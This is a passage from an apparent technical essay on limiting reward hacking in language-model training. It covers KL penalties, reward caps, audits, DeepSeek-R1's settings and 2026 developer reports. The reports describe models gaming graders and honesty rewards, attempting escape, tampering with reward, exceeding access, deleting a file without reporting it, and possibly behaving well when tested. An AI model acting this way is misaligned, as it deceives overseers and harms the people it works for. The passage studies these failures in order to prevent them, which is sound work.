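Suppose audits also catch a quarter of the accepted errors and score them 0. The average reward for an error is then 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which is less than a correct answer earns. Without the cap, it is 0.75 × 1.0 = 0.75. The table gives the hacked share at the optimum, counting errors that the judge accepted even if an audit later caught them:

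| Remedies besides the KL penalty | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 55.2% | 90.1% |
| Cap at 0.8 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| Audits that catch a quarter of errors | 13.1% | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Cap and audits | 10.0% | 2.2% | 0.3% |

A weaker KL penalty makes hacking worse with the judge alone but rarer when audits are added. With the cap and audits, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 also raises the share of all responses that are correct from 64.6% to 97.7%. A developer who chose a strong penalty to limit hacking of the judge should reconsider it after adding effective audits.

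The cap makes the audits more useful. Reviewers have to catch more than 20% of errors before an error earns less than a correct answer if there is no cap, but any catch rate above zero is enough with one. If they catch 10%, the hacked share at β = 0.1 is 31% without the cap and 7% with it.

A strong KL penalty limits how much even perfect audits can reduce hacking. At β = 0.5, with the cap in place, catching every error and scoring it 0 still leaves a hacked share of 3.3%. A lower score for caught errors can compensate. If audits catch a quarter of the errors and score them −1, the share at β = 0.5 falls from 10.0% to 6.3%. The developer should apply the audit result after transforming the judge's score, because a transform that limits rewards to between 0 and 1 would turn the −1 back into 0.

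These figures assume that reviewers never reject a correct answer. If they reject a fraction *w* of correct answers as well as a fraction *c* of errors, the capped rewards differ by 0.8(*c* − *w*). If reviewers reject a quarter of both, the rewards don't differ at all, as with a verifier whose Youden's index is zero.

The figures also assume that every error is equally likely to be caught, and this assumption matters more. Suppose reviewers always catch the clumsiest quarter of errors and never catch the rest. The overall catch rate is still 25% under the reference policy, but at β = 0.1 with the cap, the hacked share rises from 2.2% to 11.1%. Without the cap it is 48%, because the judge still gives high scores to the errors that reviewers miss. Wen and colleagues' experiments, in which training made wrong answers more convincing, suggest that real review is closer to this version. In that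 case the cap accounts for most of the reduction in hacking, and weakening the penalty without it is risky.

### Old labels and new references

A KL penalty also keeps human labels useful for longer, because the policy stays near the responses that people have already judged. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this avoids the expense of new labels but limits how much the policy can learn.

Importance sampling, a method for reweighting old samples to represent a new distribution, gives a rough measure of this trade-off. If people have labelled *n* responses from the reference, those labels are worth about

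*n*/(1 + χ²)

labels on responses from the new policy, where χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two. With the uncapped judge, 1,000 labels are worth about 580 at β = 0.5, 150 at β = 0.1 and 60 at β = 0.05. A reward model can generalise beyond the responses it was trained on, so the real loss may be smaller. Still, the policies most in need of checking are the ones about which the old labels reveal least.

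A strong penalty can also keep hacks too rare for reviewers to find. If one accepted response in 1,000 contains a particular hack, a review of 500 has only a 39% chance of including it. If the developer then lowers β because the review found no hacks, the hack could spread before anyone has labelled an example. It is safer to review the policy again after any reduction in β.

Reference resets can undo much of the benefit of a later repair. Suppose the developer trains with the uncapped judge at β = 0.1 until the policy reaches its optimum, with a hacked share of 55.2%, and then resets the reference. Only afterwards does someone notice the problem. The table shows what the same repairs achieve at β = 0.1 from each starting point:

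| Repair | Hacked share with the original reference | Hacked share after the reset |
|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.8 | 14.3% | 55.2% |
| Cap and audits that catch a quarter of errors | 2.2% | 14.3% |

After the reset, the cap only preserves the hacks the policy has already learned, and the audits only cancel the advantage the judge gave to errors before the reset. If the developer had added the cap and audits first, a reset would have preserved the low hacked share instead. When a review uncovers a hack, restoring an older reference may therefore matter as much as correcting the reward.

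### How DeepSeek-R1 combined the remedies

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first reasoning models. It is a useful example because it gives both the reward and the KL settings.

They first trained a model called R1-Zero with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic. Its reward was the equally weighted sum of two rule-based checks, one for accuracy and one for putting the reasoning inside the right tags. They did not use neural reward models for these tasks because they had found such models susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. Retraining them would also have taken more compute and complicated the process.

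R1-Zero was trained with a KL coefficient of only 0.001. Its developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the 10,400 steps of training made up 26 rounds. If each round had reached its optimum, the combined effect would have matched a single run with a coefficient of about 0.00004. A penalty this weak can steady training from one round to the next, but it does almost nothing to stop a hack that the verifier keeps rewarding. The main protection against hacking was therefore choosing tasks that rules could check well. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

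R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the researchers added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. This slightly reduced performance, but they kept the reward because people preferred the more readable result. They also loosened GRPO's clipping because tighter clipping discarded the gradients of many tokens. With the looser limit, a token's probability could rise to 11 times its previous value before clipping removed its gradient.

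Requests without a checkable answer needed reward models. The researchers trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model, had compared each pair four times in random order. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and made preferred and rejected responses similar in length overall, to reduce the bias towards long answers. They trained a separate safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

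The last stage of reinforcement learning ran for 1,700 steps and used general requests and these preference-based reward models only in the final 400. Guo and colleagues found that more steps with these rewards could lead to reward hacking. Stopping early limited how far the policy could exploit the reward models. The small KL coefficient would not have done this by itself. If the reset schedule carried over from the earlier stage, a reset at step 1,600, about 300 steps after the reward models were introduced, would have made any hack the policy had learned by then part of the reference.

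The last stage raised the model's score on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 62.1 to 87.6 and on ArenaHard, another set of open-ended requests, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its AIME accuracy hardly changed. The ArenaHard gain probably overstates the improvement, because DeepSeek-V3 had compared the training pairs using ArenaHard's prompt format. The policy may have learned what that kind of judge rates highly as well as how to be more helpful.

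People contributed mainly through demonstrations. For tasks without a reliable reward, the researchers used human annotation to create supervised data and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps. They write that scaling up reinforcement learning on such tasks remains an open problem. The paper's comparison of training stages can't show how much each precaution helped, because the rewards, data and sampling settings changed together.

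### What developers disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives the most detailed recent account of reward hacking in production. In February 2026, the company noticed that Mythos Preview, a Claude model in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model had also learned to exploit a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the training environments (the tasks together with their checks).

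The honesty reward was an added term that became a new target for reward hacking. The rollback is a more thorough repair than correcting the reward alone, for the same reason that the original reference gave better results in the example above. It discarded little training because Anthropic caught the problem within days.

By spring, Anthropic was creating environments faster than it could check them. An automated system reviewed every environment before and during training, but people had to decide what to do about each one it flagged. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration and reinstated them only after repairs.

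Human review also made some of these problems last longer, because reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms and left flawed environments in training. A hack can therefore survive if the automated monitor doesn't flag it or if a reviewer dismisses the flag. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing flags.

A policy can also learn to evade a monitor. After security incidents in July, Anthropic added a classifier to its higher-risk training environments to detect attempts to escape from them. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Simply subtracting reward for every detected attempt would train the model partly to avoid detection.

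To see what happens without such precautions, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments that it knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved to the same degree. This is good evidence that hackable environments can cause serious misbehaviour, but weaker evidence for any particular remedy, because Anthropic did not compare KL penalties, reward transforms and audits.

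Even the developer can find it hard to trace a change in behaviour to its cause. Anthropic later assessed four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. It searched its training data for the source of the models' biased reasoning, their tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing, but found no single root cause. In a simulation of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Anthropic thinks updated training environments explain the improvement in biased reasoning. Its finding that adding more environments designed to teach good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a separate test supports this explanation.

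Outsiders have less information. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safety, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

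OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Rates can also differ widely between models from the same developer, as Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in only 8.0% of runs. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations.

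Such rates help a customer choose a model, but they don't show which remedy worked. The models differ in their original training, verifiers, tasks and safety training as well as in any KL penalty, reward shaping or human review. A low rate might come from verifiers that left little to exploit, in which case the remedies hardly mattered. It might also come from a model that behaves well when it suspects a test. Højmark and colleagues' work on graders suggests this is possible. To separate the remedies' effects, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same tasks with every combination of the three remedies, which takes eight runs, and then check the results against labels not used in training.
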